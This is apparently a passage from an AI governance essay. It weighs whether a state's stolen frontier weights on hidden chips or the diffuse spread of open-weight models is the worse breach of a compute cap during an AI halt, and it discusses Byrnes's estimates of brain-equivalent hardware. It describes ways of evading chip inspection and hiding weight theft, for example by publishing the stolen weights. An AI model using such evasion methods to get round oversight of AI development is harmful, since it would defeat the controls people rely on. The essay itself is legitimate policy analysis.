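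Published weights cannot be recalled. Woodward and Rogoyski compare them to encryption software, which the US classed as a munition in the 1990s. The export controls failed as the methods spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely dropped them by 2000. A state's stolen copy is just as hard to destroy, since it may be on a drive in any safe. But a government can agree to put its chips back under inspection in exchange for concessions and enforce that decision on its own researchers, while nobody can make such an agreement for the thousands of strangers who hold published weights.

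### Which is the more serious breach

None of the proposals for a cap directly ranks the two routes. Astral Codex Ten comes closest in its account of what could go wrong if the *AI 2040* deal lasted too long. It lists the collapse of the deal first, a state's hidden chips second, and, third, the steady improvement of chips and algorithms until dangerous AI needs no more hardware than a university might have. But that third risk concerns people who train new models, not criminals who use downloaded ones.

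The state route is clearly the worse breach of a cap meant to stop AI from rapidly improving itself. Rapid self-improvement takes a large research program that runs for months or years, and only a state could run one outside the rules. With 500,000 H100e, a state could run between 120,000 and 1.4 million copies of a frontier-size model while also doing experiments. It could train a successor, keep the results secret and put them to military use. Small groups working separately on existing methods could break the cap every day for years and still add very little to the world's AI research.

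The argument that the diffuse route is worse applies to a government that cares mainly about hacking, fraud or biological weapons. Such a government should worry most about how many people have a capable model, because any one of them could do harm. It can deter a state, which has cities and an economy to lose, more easily than an anonymous criminal. It also cannot undo the release of a model that seemed safe to publish but turns out to have dangerous skills.

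A long halt would strengthen this second argument. If frontier models stopped improving but small ones did not, a home computer might match the halted frontier within one or two years, based on the lags Epoch AI and Osman give. Small models would probably improve more slowly than before, because developers often train them on the answers of newer, larger ones. A ban on AI research could slow them further if governments enforced it. Otherwise, skills that only a few companies had when the halt began would become available to anyone with a gaming graphics card. The halt would still delay more capable models, but it would protect less and less against misuse.

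### If algorithms came to need little hardware

The ranking would change if AI research stopped needing a lot of hardware. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can, will eventually run on a single gaming card. Human researchers manage with one brain each, so Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what a good enough algorithm would need. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average:

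10^14 × (0.1 to 1) = 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second

Byrnes therefore considers 10^14 operations a second a very conservative upper limit, and an RTX 4090 performs about 8.3 × 10^13. Byrnes also argues that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit easily on the card.

One commenter objects that the brain's signals are sparse, with most synapses silent at any moment, and that graphics chips handle such work very differently from a brain. The chip might have to fetch a different number from memory for each signal. Even at one byte per fetch, 10^14 signals a second would require reading 100 terabytes a second, about 50 times what the best gaming cards can do.

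A second commenter, who designs inference chips, thinks the problem is the total amount of memory. The commenter estimates 68 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 68 terabytes, or 960 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, costing about $24 million. Many companies could afford that, but it is roughly 300 H100e, almost 20 times the MIRI draft's limit for unregistered clusters.

The disagreement is about whether a machine has to copy the brain's wiring or only do what the wiring does. The second commenter assumes that every synapse holds information worth storing, and the resulting figure is more than 5,000 times Byrnes's estimate of what the brain has learned. No evidence so far settles the question. Today's leading models fit the commenters' view better, because they need hundreds of gigabytes or more and still do some things worse than people.

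Even if Byrnes is right about the limit, someone still has to find the algorithm. Byrnes expects it to come from researchers who test small models and publish their findings, and thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train superhuman AI from scratch. Research on small models is also the most likely way for small actors to undermine a cap. A firm with 16 unregistered H100s can test small models continuously, with dozens of copies of an open-weight model helping, so it might find a better method before a large laboratory does. Any one firm is unlikely to succeed, but there is a better chance that at least one of thousands will.

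The AI Futures Project would steer companies towards progress that does not spread easily, such as huge libraries of training exercises and methods that only work at large scale. It accepts that any hidden project would get a new method as soon as somebody published it. Even then, a state would still have the most AI researchers. By Byrnes's figure, a project with 500,000 H100e could run about five million AIs at human speed, while the owner of a gaming card could run one.

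If people could train dangerous AI on academic hardware, a compute cap would no longer work against anyone. According to Astral Codex Ten, agreements between parties that do not trust each other would then become impossible, because anybody could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. In that case the diffuse route would be a worse breach than the state route, because the US and China could still try to bargain with each other but not with tens of thousands of research groups.

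### If the thief published the weights

A thief could also post a stolen frontier model online. A criminal or an angry employee might do it for attention, and a state might do it to destroy an American company's advantage. Publication could help a cheating state hide a theft, since inspectors who found the model in its data centers could no longer tell whether the state had stolen or downloaded it.

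If the weights became public, hobbyists would gain little at first because the model would be far too big for their machines. Groups with 64 or more linked chips could use it immediately, and criminals would get the newest hacking skills months earlier than otherwise. Within weeks or months, other developers could train smaller models on its answers, and some of those would run on home computers. The risk of misuse would be much greater than if a state kept the weights to itself.

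Publishing the stolen weights would add no chips, so small groups would still be unable to run a large research program. Other governments would gain the most, because several have enough AI chips within their borders but lack the skill or the willingness to steal a frontier model. One theft could therefore lead to several state projects that get around the cap, each with the newest model. The state that stole the weights would lose its advantage over these governments, so it has good reason to keep the weights secret.

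### If the state already had an equal model

If China's own models caught up with the American ones, China would gain almost nothing from stolen weights, but running its own model on the same chips would undermine the compute cap just as much.

Open-weight models already give a state some of what it would gain by stealing frontier weights. A government with no AI companies can run K3 on a hidden cluster without hacking anyone, and give up only a few months of progress. Companies that publish weights for hobbyists are therefore also supplying any government that wants to cheat. As open-weight models get closer to the frontier, the cap depends less on how well laboratories guard their weights and more on whether inspectors know where the chips are.
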